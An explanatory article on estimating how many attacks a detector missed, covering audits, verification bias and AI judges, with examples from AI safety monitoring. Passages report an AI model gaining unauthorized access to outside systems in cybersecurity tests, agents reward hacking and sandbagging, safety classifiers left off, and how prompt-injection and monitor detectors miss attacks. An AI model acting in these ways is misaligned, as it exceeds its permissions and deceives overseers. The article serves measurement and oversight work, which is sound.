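# Estimating the attacks a detector missed when undetected failures leave no trace

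## Why a detector's own records cannot show what it missed

A detector is any system, automated or human, that marks some events as suspected attacks and lets the rest pass. Banks run fraud models on card payments, companies run intrusion alarms on their networks, and AI developers run classifiers and monitors on requests to their models. Each system records what it flags, and people review those events, so after a while the operator knows fairly well how often an alarm is right. It is much harder to know how many attacks the detector missed, because a missed attack looks like ordinary traffic in the logs and nobody has a reason to review it.

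*Security Product Efficacy*, a 2025 post on the personal blog of an engineer who works on Microsoft Defender, compares the problem to having a child grade his own maths test right after finishing it, without an answer key. The child still believes the answers he wrote, so he would mark the wrong ones correct.

### Four outcomes and four measures

Every event ends in one of four ways. If the detector flags it, it is either a caught attack or a false alarm. If the detector lets it pass, it is either a missed attack or a correct pass. The basic measures follow from these:

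- Recall is the share of all real attacks that the detector flagged: caught attacks divided by caught plus missed. The miss rate is one minus recall.
- Precision is the share of flagged events that are real attacks: caught attacks divided by caught attacks plus false alarms.
- Prevalence is the share of all events that are attacks.
- Coverage is the share of activity that the detector looks at in the first place. It cannot flag anything outside that share.

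*Remember the Recall*, a USENIX column by Geer and Roytman (2018), explains that epidemiologists call recall "sensitivity" and precision "predictive value positive". The column later uses "recall" for the percentage of investigated alerts that are malicious, which is precision, so it is worth checking the definition behind any published figure. It also shows that plain accuracy is useless for rare events, because if one machine in a hundred is infected, guessing that every machine is clean is 99% accurate.

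The running example is an invented service that handles 10 million requests a month. Its detector scans all of them, so coverage is complete. The detector flags 1,000 requests, and reviewers read every one and confirm 800 attacks. Another 200 attacks get through without anyone at the service knowing.

| | Attack | Not an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 200 | 9,998,800 | 9,999,000 |
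| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Precision and recall both happen to be 0.8, and prevalence is 1 in 10,000. The operator sees only the top row and the right-hand column.

Of the 1,000 attacks, 750 follow a familiar pattern and 250 use a novel method. The detector caught 712 of the familiar attacks, a recall of 0.95, and 88 of the novel ones, a recall of 0.35. Novel attacks therefore make up 11% of the attacks the operator knows about but 81% of those that got through. An operator who studies only the caught attacks gets a skewed picture of what attackers are doing, as well as an incomplete one. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on language models that label data for economists, similarly distinguishes how many cases a label misses from which ones it misses. In its data on job advertisements, pay for the remote jobs that the model missed differed by about 6% from pay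 for the ones it caught.

### What the reviewed flags settle, and what they leave open

Precision can be calculated directly from the records by dividing 800 by 1,000. If there were too many flags to read, a random sample of them would be enough. Recall requires the number of missed attacks, so someone has to search the requests the system let pass. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes the same distinction for social media platforms, treating precision as statistically simple and recall as the hard part. In the running example, the search would find one missed attack per 50,000 unflagged requests.

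How little the records constrain recall is easy to work out. Call the number of missed attacks M. Then

recall = 800 / (800 + M).

The records show only that M, the number of missed attacks, is a whole number between 0 and 9,999,000, the number of unflagged requests. Recall could therefore range from 800 / 9,999,800, or about 0.00008, if every unflagged request was an attack, to 1 if none was. Every possible value of M fits the records equally well.

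The lower end is implausible, and the operator could rule it out with an assumption. Economists call this approach partial identification. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020), which applies it to early COVID-19 testing, describes it as drawing bounds from imperfect data and "weak but credible assumptions". If the operator can defend the claim that at most one request in 1,000 is an attack, there are at most 10,000 attacks and recall is at least 0.08. To raise that lower bound to 0.5, the operator would have to assume at most 1,600 attacks in total, which means assuming most of what the estimate is supposed to establish.

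Reviewing more of the flagged events does not reveal the missed attacks either. *Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* (2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which each event gets a score and the operator investigates only those above a threshold, leaving the operator "blind to the number of missed detections".

Dividing the attacks a detector caught by all known attacks overstates its recall. With only the reviewed flags to go on, the result is 800 out of 800, or 100%. If customers then report 20 of the missed attacks, it falls to 800 out of 820, or 97.6%, still far above the true 80%. Medical screening trials can have the same problem. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, a methods paper on such trials, contrasts an all-knowing observer with the study's investigator, who assumes that a participant is healthy unless a diagnosis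 turns up during the trial. Cases that the tests miss and that no doctor diagnoses in time are left out of the denominator. This error is generally called verification bias, and it occurs because which events get a label depends on the detector's own verdict.

### "No incidents seen"

Two services could each report a month with no flags, one because its detector is perfect and no attacks came, the other because its detector is broken and missed 1,000 attacks. Their records would be identical, so nobody could tell from them which detector works. With zero catches, the formula becomes 0 / (0 + M), which is undefined if M is 0 and equals 0 for any other M.

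An absence of detections can also mean that nobody looked in the right place. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a July 2026 review of transcripts from the company's past cybersecurity tests. The review found three cases in which Anthropic's model Claude had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of outside organizations. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, all those in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, but it had overlooked a set. Staff came across that set in August while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

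That was a failure of coverage, because the scan could not flag a transcript it never read. Anthropic then expanded the scan to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and sent 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This deals with much of the coverage problem, but it is weaker evidence about the scan's recall, because a scan that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and earlier searches had already found these four.

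Coverage can also fail on a larger scale without leaving a trace. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's safety classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Any recall figure for those classifiers in that period describes only the traffic they ran on.

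Recall over all attacks equals the share of attacks that fall inside the covered traffic times the detector's recall on that traffic. Suppose a detector covers 90% of requests and catches 80% of the attacks in them. If attackers find the uncovered 10% and send half their attacks through it, overall recall is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The 90% coverage figure doesn't reveal this because it measures the share of requests covered, not the share of attacks.

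### What counts as an attack, and what counts as flagged

Before anyone estimates recall they have to say what it is the recall of, and the choices matter more than they look.

Recall can be measured over all attempts or only over attacks that would have worked. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors that screen harmful requests to a language model. They caught requests the model would refuse anyway 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests it would answer. Recall over all attempts therefore overstates what these monitors prevent, because a catch prevents something only if the model would have complied.

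The unit of counting also matters. The Defender engineer asks whether to count unique files or individual encounters with them, and an operator can similarly count requests or campaigns. Suppose the 1,000 attacks in the running example came from 100 campaigns of ten requests each, and the detector's recall per request is 0.8. If it misses each request independently with probability 0.2, the chance that it misses all ten in a campaign is about one in ten million, so the operator learns of practically every campaign. If it instead misses every request in 20 campaigns and none in the other 80, the operator learns of only those 80.

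The definition of "flagged" can matter most. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own detector, CASCADE, record by record. In systems where a language model calls outside tools, CASCADE screens for prompt injection, which is text that smuggles instructions to the model. It can allow a text, block it, or, when uncertain, refer it to a human. The test corpus held 5,000 texts, 3,479 of them malicious. In one run, CASCADE blocked 28 of the malicious texts and referred 3,269.

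In the same run on the same texts, recall is 3,297 / 3,479, or 94.77%, if a referral counts as a flag, and 28 / 3,479, or 0.80%, if only a block counts. Counting only blocks also lowers precision from 94.88% to 54.90%, because 23 of the 51 blocked texts were harmless. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then switched on an optional stage in which a local language model reviews some of the uncertain cases. This stage moved 1,492 texts from "refer" to "block" and raised block-only recall to 42.28%, while recall with referrals included stayed at 94.77%.

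The correct number depends on what happens to the referrals, which made up 68.5% of all the texts. If people read every referral and judge it correctly, the whole system catches 94.77%, but if they only have time for a random tenth, it catches about 10%. A published recall figure means little unless the reader knows which of these situations it describes. In the running example, each attack request counts separately, attempts count whether or not they would have worked, and a request counts as flagged only because a reviewer reads it.

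### Why recall on a benchmark does not carry over

The people who assemble a benchmark know which items are attacks, so they can measure a detector's recall by counting how many it caught. Its recall on live traffic may not be the same.

Recall is an average over a mix of attacks, and the benchmark's builders choose its mix. The detector in the running example scores 0.92 on a test set with 95% familiar attacks and 5% novel ones, but 0.80 on the service's live mix. If attackers notice what works and half of next month's attacks are novel, the same detector will score 0.65. Test sets also lean almost inevitably toward familiar attacks, because people build them from attacks that somebody has already recognized. The Defender engineer adds that these collections often contain files that are no longer harmful, such as exploits for software patched decades ago.

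The CASCADE corpus shows how much the construction of a test set can affect measured recall. About two thirds of its records consist of a text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the four wrappers used for malicious texts each contain a telltale phrase. A rule that checks only a record's opening characters, not the text inside the wrapper, reaches 72.84% recall with no false alarms, compared with 61.05% recall for a 93-pattern rule engine tested on the same corpus. The full detector's recall drops from 94.77% to 85.84% on distinct texts without wrappers, and even the lower figure is probably too high because the developers had access to the corpus while they built the detector.

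High recall on a test may not reflect detection. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in clean runs of AI agents and asked AI judges to find them. One judge received only outcomes, and for 200 of the faults its input was identical to the input from the clean run, so it could not detect them. Its recall on these faults still ranged from 34% to 76%, depending on the type of fault, because it flagged the clean versions just as often.

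Precision on a benchmark carries over to deployment even less well, because it depends on how common attacks are. Nearly 70% of the CASCADE corpus is malicious. In the running example, where 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, a detector with the same recall and the same 11.70% false-alarm rate would flag 948 attacks along with about 1.17 million harmless requests. Its precision would fall from 94.88% to under 0.1%. The operator would notice that drop within a day, but a fall in recall would produce no such signal.

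### What has to come from outside

The missed attacks are among the 9,999,000 unflagged requests, and estimating their number requires information that does not depend on the detector's verdict. Reviewers can label requests chosen independently of the detector, for instance at random. A second channel, such as another detector or user reports, can find attacks independently, and the operator can check how many of them the detector also caught. The operator can also insert a known number of attacks into the traffic and measure the fraction the detector catches. Later events can also show whether a request was an attack, as when a cardholder disputes a payment that the bank's fraud model let through.

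## Random audits of unflagged traffic

The most direct way to estimate the number of missed attacks is to have people review a random sample of unflagged requests and scale up the result, much as tax authorities audit a random sample of returns. Each unflagged request is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its detector score, so attacks should make up about the same share of the sample as of all unflagged requests. This method requires no assumptions about how attackers behave.

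Call the share of unflagged requests that reviewers audit f. If they audit a tenth and find 20 attacks, there are probably about 20 / 0.1 = 200 in total. With TP (true positives) for the number of attacks among the flagged requests, the estimate is

recall = TP / (TP + found / f).

In the running example this gives 800 / (800 + 200) = 0.8, which is correct. But auditing a tenth of the unflagged requests means reading about a million of them every month.

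Suppose the service can do 10,000 reviews instead. Then f is about 0.001, and reviewers will find 0.2 missed attacks on average. About 82% of the time they will find none, and the formula gives a recall of 1. About 16% of the time they will find one, which scales up to 1,000 missed attacks and a recall of 0.44. Two finds give 0.29, and no possible estimate is close to the true recall of 0.8.

Averaging over many such audits doesn't fix this. The estimated number of missed attacks averages 200, which is the true number, but the estimated recall averages about 0.90. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) shows the same upward bias in document searches. In one example, the true recall is 0.25, but estimates from 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents average 0.31. Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own system this way have an incentive to use a small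 sample, because it is less likely to turn up a miss.

### What an audit with no finds can prove

An operator whose reviewers find nothing should report an upper limit on the missed attacks instead of a recall of 1. Let p be the share of unflagged requests that are attacks. The chance that one randomly drawn request is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make an empty audit less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives solves

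(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 / n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If reviewers check 10,000 requests and find no attacks, p is at most 3 in 10,000. That allows about 3,000 missed attacks among the 9,999,000 unflagged requests, so recall is at least 800 / 3,800, or 0.21. The records alone allowed a recall as low as 0.00008, so the audit narrows the range considerably. But the operator still can't tell whether the detector catches every attack or misses nearly four in five.

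Larger audits give tighter limits on the number of missed attacks, but they are also less likely to find none. The table shows both effects for a detector that missed 200 attacks.

| Requests audited | Average number of finds | Chance of no finds | Most missed attacks, if no finds | Lowest recall, if no finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 3,000 | 0.21 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 37% | 600 | 0.57 |
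| 150,000 | 3 | 5% | 200 | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 60 | 0.93 |

To bring the limit down to 200, reviewers have to read 150,000 requests and find no attacks. If the detector really missed 200, this happens only 5% of the time, and reviewers would typically find about three. Finding three gives the correct estimates of 200 missed attacks and a recall of 0.8, but the 95% upper limit is then about 517, so the operator can only show that recall is above 0.61. Reading 150,000 requests at a minute each takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

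The operator could spread the work over 15 months at 10,000 reviews a month. The result would be an average over that period, and both the detector and the attackers would probably change during it.

A better audit design can't avoid most of this labeling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study filters that select items from a large collection for later review. They prove that to show a filter missed fewer than m relevant items, without assuming where those items might be, reviewers must label a number of excluded items proportional to N / m, where N is the size of the excluded pool.

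The proof compares a case where the filter has missed nothing with one where m relevant items are hidden at random among the N excluded items. If reviewers look at T of the excluded items, the chance that they see any hidden ones is at most mT / N, even if they choose each item based on what they have already seen. When T is much smaller than N / m, the audit will usually look the same in both cases, so any procedure that approves the filter in one case will usually approve it in the other.

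In the running example, with m set to 200 and a 5% chance of error allowed in each direction, the theorem requires at least 45,000 reviews on average, even if the detector has missed nothing. The simple random audit needs about 150,000, so a better design could reduce the number of reviews by at most a factor of a little over three, unless the operator is willing to rely on a guess about where the missed attacks are.

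Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also require the operator to finalize the detector before seeing the audit's labels. This condition is easy to break, because engineers who find missed attacks will want to adjust the detector to catch them. Once they do, the audit's results no longer apply to the detector in use, and they need a new sample. The limits also assume that reviewers recognize every attack they read. If reviewers recognize only half, the upper limit on missed attacks doubles.

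### Verification bias and the Begg-Greenes correction

Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because the definitive test for a disease is often invasive and doctors mostly reserve it for people whose first test was positive. The resulting verification bias inflates sensitivity, or recall. The standard remedy is a correction by the statisticians Begg and Greenes, which scales up each group of patients by the share of it that doctors verified:

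recall = (a / f₁) / (a / f₁ + b / f₀).

Here a is the number of verified cases among people who tested positive, and f₁ is the share of those people whom doctors verified. b and f₀ are the same quantities for people who tested negative. In the running example, reviewers read every flagged request, so f₁ is 1 and the formula becomes the audit estimator above.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the correction with 500 imaginary patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Counting only the biopsied patients gives a sensitivity of 50 / 55, or 91%. The correction scales the cancer counts up to all the patients in each group, from 50 to 67 and from 5 to 50, which lowers the sensitivity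 to 57%.

The correction assumes that the verified negatives are typical of all the negatives. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, therefore recommend verifying a random share of the people who test negative. Without that, the correction may depend on very few people. In their own prostate study, only one of the 221 men who tested negative on all three screening tests had a biopsy, and he had it because software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The formula would assign cancer to the other 220 if he had it, and to none of them if he didn't. The corrected sensitivities were close to the uncorrected ones, but that is very little evidence about how many of those 220 men had cancer.

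The same problem arises if analysts choose unflagged requests because they look odd, or review only those reported in customer complaints. Dividing the number of attacks found by f doesn't correct for this non-random selection.

A company can also overestimate its detector's sensitivity if it fully investigates each flagged request but takes only a quick look at each audited one. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that the same bias arises in diagnostic studies when positives get a better reference test than negatives.

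### How the correction fails when there are few finds

Even when the assumption holds, the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding five cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans gives a corrected sensitivity of 57%. Finding four gives 63%, three 69%, two 77%, one 87% and none 100%. A different result for one patient out of 500 can change the estimate by more than ten points.

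To see how much this matters, Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease. The test had an AUC of 0.75, meaning that a random sick person had a 75% chance of scoring higher than a random healthy one. They then hid about 90% of the diagnoses. The chance of verification was 0.6% for people in the lowest tenth of test scores and 34% for those in the highest tenth. Since only the test score affected who got verified, the correction's assumption held exactly.

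In the first five runs, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.852. Over 2,000 runs the average was 0.758, so the correction had removed almost all the bias. But the middle 95% of the estimates ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. By the paper's estimate, the study of 5,000 people was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

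Verifying more people helped only if it turned up more false negatives. In one version, Cronin and Vickers verified 60% of the participants but hardly any from the lowest-scoring third, and interval coverage fell to 67%. Coverage rose to 93% when they verified only 10% but spread them more evenly across the scores. An operator therefore can't make up for a lack of reviews among unflagged requests by reading more flagged ones.

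Estimates in published studies are also less stable when they rest on few false negatives. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because doctors had found no false negatives among the women they examined. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single false negative would have lowered it to 70%. A heart-imaging study found 32 false negatives and had a corrected sensitivity of 65%. Finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed that figure by only three points.

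### The prostate trial that also biopsied men with low readings

Screening for prostate cancer shows how large the gap can be. The PSA test measures the level of a prostate protein in the blood, and doctors usually recommended a biopsy only if the level was above about 4 nanograms per milliliter. Studies based on this practice made the test look fairly sensitive. MDedge's *Screening for prostate cancer* cites a meta-analysis that put sensitivity at 72.1%, based on studies that performed biopsies after an abnormal PSA or physical examination. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test*, an analysis of a Finnish screening trial, gives an uncorrected figure of 86.3%. The denominator of that figure includes only cancers found by screening or before the next round, so it omits any that remained undetected throughout.

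In the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, a US study that ran from 1993 to 2003, investigators recommended a biopsy after seven years to every man without a cancer diagnosis, whatever his PSA level. Coltman, Crawford and colleagues (2004), in *Prevalence of prostate cancer among men with a prostate-specific antigen level*, studied 2,950 men in the placebo group who had the final biopsy and had never had a PSA level above 4.0 or an abnormal examination. These men would have had no reason for a biopsy in ordinary practice, but the biopsies found cancer in 449 of them (15.2%).

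In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues used the trial to calculate the test's sensitivity. At a cutoff of 4.1, close to the usual one, sensitivity was 20.5%, so the test missed about four in five of the cancers that biopsies could find.

Verification bias doesn't account for the whole difference between 20.5% and the earlier figures. The trial admitted only men with a PSA level of 3.0 or lower, which excluded many of the cancers the test would have caught most easily. About a third of the men in Ankerst and colleagues' analysis never had a biopsy.

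The studies also counted different things as cancer. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, relays a caution that cancers in men with low PSA levels are less likely to be clinically significant, and that autopsy studies had already suggested a rate of around 15%. Of the 449 cancers, 67 had a Gleason score of 7 or more, which marks the more aggressive tumors. The test was also better at picking out aggressive cancers, with an AUC of 0.827 for the highest grades versus 0.678 for any cancer. The operator of an attack detector should likewise decide, before the audit, whether to count attempts that would never have worked.

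### The elusion test in legal document review

In lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of documents for the ones relevant to the case. Lawyers often use software that learns from their decisions and ranks the remaining documents, and they stop before reviewing them all. To check for relevant documents they missed, they can count the relevant ones in a random sample of the unreviewed documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which is the same quantity as p in the rule of three.

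A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) describes "an odd fixation" on that number in the field. Low elusion can be misleading when relevant items are rare. In the running example, elusion is 0.002%, but it would be only 0.01% if the detector had caught nothing, which is far smaller than the two-point margin.

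For a proportion r estimated from n cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n), which is largest when r is 0.5. At that value, a margin of 0.05 requires n of about 385. Recall is a proportion of the relevant documents, so estimating it this precisely requires a sample with about 385 relevant ones. Yang and colleagues note that if 1% of documents are relevant, this means sampling about 38,500 documents, which they consider too expensive in many settings.

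At the running example's prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the sample would need 3.85 million requests. The operator can review fewer because reviewers have already read every flagged request, so only the number of missed attacks is uncertain. Reaching a five-point margin around a recall of 0.8 would still take about 1.6 million reviews, a sixth of the month's traffic, and would find about 33 missed attacks.

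A better formula for the interval doesn't help much either. Webber found that the normal approximation then in use often gave intervals that missed the true recall too frequently. The method Webber recommends starts with a probability distribution for the number of relevant documents in each group and updates it with the sample. It then simulates many possible pairs of totals, calculates the recall for each, and reports the middle 95% of the results. For the audit of 10,000 requests that found no attacks, this gives an interval for recall from about 0.24 to 1.

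A small audit can work well when targets are more common. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a filter that selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Reviewers read 300 of the excluded sentences and find nothing relevant, which limits the number missed to 853. They also read 500 of the selected sentences and find 100 relevant, so the filter caught at least 4,983. Together, these limits put recall at 85% or higher with 95% confidence. 800 reviews were enough because relevant sentences make up several percent of the collection. But finding one relevant sentence among the 300 excluded ones would have raised the limit on missed sentences to 1,287.

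Lawyers have also learned not to keep re-estimating recall until the estimate is high enough. Lewis and colleagues analyze a common rule under which a document review stops as soon as estimated recall reaches its target. Random error sometimes pushes the estimate above the target too early, and the review then stops too soon. In their simplest example, with a target of 0.5 and a sample of ten relevant documents, true recall at the stopping point averages about 0.45. An operator who audits in batches and publishes the first satisfactory result would overstate recall for the same reason.

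### Why platforms can measure prevalence this way

Large social media platforms use random samples to measure how much prohibited content they miss. Facebook (2019) describes the basic method, which is to sample the content that people saw and label which of it violates the rules. The company calls the result prevalence, meaning the share of views that went to violating content, not the share of posts that violate the rules. YouTube publishes a similar measure called the violative view rate.

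Facebook (2021) prefers this measure to its "proactive rate", the share of removed content that it found before a user reported it, because the proactive rate leaves out everything that neither the company nor its users caught. The proactive rate for hate speech was over 97%. In the random sample, about five in every 10,000 views were of hate speech.

These figures depend on the labels as well as the sample. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose because the company improved its measurement, while actual views of such content did not increase.

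Prevalence also doesn't measure recall, since it could fall because the detector improved, because people posted less prohibited content or because the platform showed it to fewer people. To calculate recall in the same units, a platform would need to know how many views the removed posts would have received if left up, which it can't observe. The difference may not matter much to a platform that mainly wants to know what its users see, but an operator who wants to know how well a detector works still needs the number of attacks it caught.

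The method suits platforms because the violations they measure are fairly common. To estimate a small rate to within a fifth of its value, reviewers need to find about 96 cases, whatever the total traffic. At five violations per 10,000 views, that means labeling about 192,000 views. Missed attacks in the running example are 25 times rarer, so the same precision would take millions of reviews a month.

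Random audits are expensive even at the rates of violating content found on platforms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), a paper from Pinterest, says that frequent studies are slow because violations are rare and human labels are costly. Pinterest's system takes daily samples that favor riskier and more widely seen content, corrects for the unequal chances of selection, and uses a language model to label the samples.

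## Targeted audits and AI reviewers

Nearly all the requests reviewed in a random audit are ones that nobody would suspect. Sampling riskier requests more heavily, as Pinterest does, finds more attacks with the same number of reviews.

### Weighting each find by its chance of selection

The standard correction for unequal chances of selection is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. Each missed attack that reviewers find counts as one over its chance of selection, π:

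estimated missed attacks = sum of 1 / π over all the finds.

An attack with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten when selected, so it adds exactly one to the estimate on average. This holds even if the operator guessed badly about where the attacks are. The only requirement is that every unflagged request has some chance of selection, because an attack with no chance can never be counted.

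The simplest design divides the unflagged requests into groups, or strata, by detector score. Suppose that in the running example, the 50,000 requests scoring just below the threshold contain 150 of the 200 missed attacks, and the other 9,949,000 contain 50. The operator reviews 5,000 requests from each group.

Reviewers find about 15 attacks near the threshold. Each counts as ten, which gives the correct estimate of 150. A random audit would need 150 times as many reviews to find that many.

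In the other group, each request has about a 1 in 1,990 chance of being selected. About 97.5% of the time, reviewers find no attacks there, so the estimated total is around 150 attacks and estimated recall is 0.84. The rest of the time, they usually find one attack, which counts as 1,990 attacks and lowers estimated recall to 0.27.

Moving half of the 10,000 reviews to the suspicious requests weakens the guarantee on recall. By the rule of three, finding no attacks in 5,000 reviews of the larger group still allows about 6,000 missed attacks there, so recall could be as low as 0.12. With 10,000 random reviews and no attacks found, recall would be at least 0.21.

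The audit does improve the lower bound on missed attacks. With 15 finds, the operator can be 95% confident that at least 92 attacks got through near the threshold, so recall is at most about 0.90. Targeted audits are good at showing that a detector is worse than its owner thinks, but they are much less useful for showing that it works.

Most of the uncertainty comes from confident misses, attacks the detector scored as clearly harmless. If the audit selects requests independently, each missed attack adds (1 − π) / π to the variance of the estimate, where π is its probability of being selected. The 150 attacks near the threshold add 9 each, or 1,350. The 50 confident misses add almost 2,000 each, or about 99,000. The standard deviation is the square root of the sum, about 317 attacks, compared with 447 for a random audit of the same size.

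The best split would put about 1,100 of the 10,000 reviews near the threshold and the rest elsewhere, which would lower the standard deviation to 250. But an operator couldn't work out that split without already knowing where the missed attacks are.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) avoid this problem by allocating reviews to each stratum in proportion to its size. Within a stratum, they favor items whose scores suggest an error and weight the results to compensate. They compared this method with random sampling on six datasets. On images of handwritten digits, its mean squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth that of random sampling.

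Weighting can also do worse than random sampling. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, weighting by score alone was slightly less efficient because the scores pointed to the wrong cases. Combining weighting with strata was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro show that even the combined method has no guaranteed advantage if the scores are misleading enough. The lowest error rate in their datasets was 0.44%, 220 times the rate of missed attacks in the running example.

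The detector's own score is a poor way to find the attacks it confidently missed, so it helps to choose requests for review by some other signal. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) uses another signal to find false positives in tasks where a model decides whether two items match. It samples more heavily from pairs whose embeddings (a language model's numerical summaries of the text) are close together. A uniform sample large enough to contain one error on average would contain none about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time.

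### AI judges and their false alarms

A language model can read far more requests than people can, so an operator might use one as the reviewer. But suppose the reviewer wrongly calls 0.1% of harmless requests attacks. In a random audit of 10,000 unflagged requests, it would report about 10 false finds and 0.2 real ones on average. Scaling these counts up to all unflagged requests gives an estimate of about 10,200 missed attacks and a recall of 0.07.

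The standard remedy is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from the study of disease prevalence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for AI judges. Let θ be the true share of attacks, Se the judge's sensitivity, and Sp its specificity, the share of harmless requests that it correctly clears. The share of requests that it calls attacks is then

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

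Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose the judge reads all 9,999,000 unflagged requests, catches 80% of the attacks, and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It reports 160 real attacks and 9,999 false ones, and the formula correctly returns 200 attacks. If the operator believes the false-alarm rate is 0.09%, the formula returns about 1,450. At 0.11%, it returns a negative number.

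Measuring the false-alarm rate accurately enough is harder than doing the audit. People would have to verify about 38 million harmless requests, nearly four months of traffic, to measure it to within 0.001 percentage points. Even then, the estimate of missed attacks could be off by about 125.

The correction works better when the judge is detecting something common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers make similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. With those figures, the formula gives a negative estimate whenever the judge labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, and the paper sets such estimates to zero.

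In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five models as judges of AI agent transcripts. The transcripts came from MALT, a dataset that the evaluation group METR had labeled for misbehavior. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on the task's scoring) and about 80% of the sandbagging (hiding what the agent can do). Hall and Thompson similarly conclude that the judges are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not for catching nearly every case.

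Even estimating how common bad transcripts are requires the judge's error rates to stay the same on the operator's traffic. Suppose 2% of the transcripts are bad, and the judge was measured to catch 80% of bad transcripts with 5% false alarms. If the false-alarm rate on the operator's traffic is 6%, an estimate that corrects for 5% will be 3.3% instead of 2%. The judge's sensitivity may also differ on that traffic, because METR produced most of the sandbagging cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from the transcript.

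MALT's labels can also hide misses. Nobody manually reviewed 8,229 of its 10,919 transcripts. These are labeled benign because nobody detected or induced any misbehavior, and about 6% of those labels are probably wrong. If a judge passes a mislabeled transcript, the test scores the judge as correct, and if the judge flags it, the test records a false alarm.

The correction fails completely if the judge never flags anything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People found 23 defects in a batch of 100 test conversations, but the automated check flagged none of the conversations. With a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the formula becomes 0 / 0.

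The judge had detected many such defects. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the cart or order confirmation, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The pass-or-fail check ignored the form anyway. An operator who gets no reports from a judge should read some of its raw notes before concluding that it detected nothing.

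### Adding people after the judge

People can remove the false alarms by reading every request the judge reports. In the running example, they would read 10,159 requests and confirm 160 missed attacks instead of 0.2.

This still leaves the 40 attacks that both the detector and the judge passed. Dividing 160 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.8 would give the correct total, but the operator would have to know the judge's sensitivity on attacks the detector missed. Otherwise someone has to audit the requests that the judge cleared. If reviewers check 10,000 of those at random and find nothing, there could still be about 3,000 more missed attacks, and the detector's recall could be as low as 0.20. That lower bound is no better than the one from the simple random audit, even though the operator has found many more attacks.

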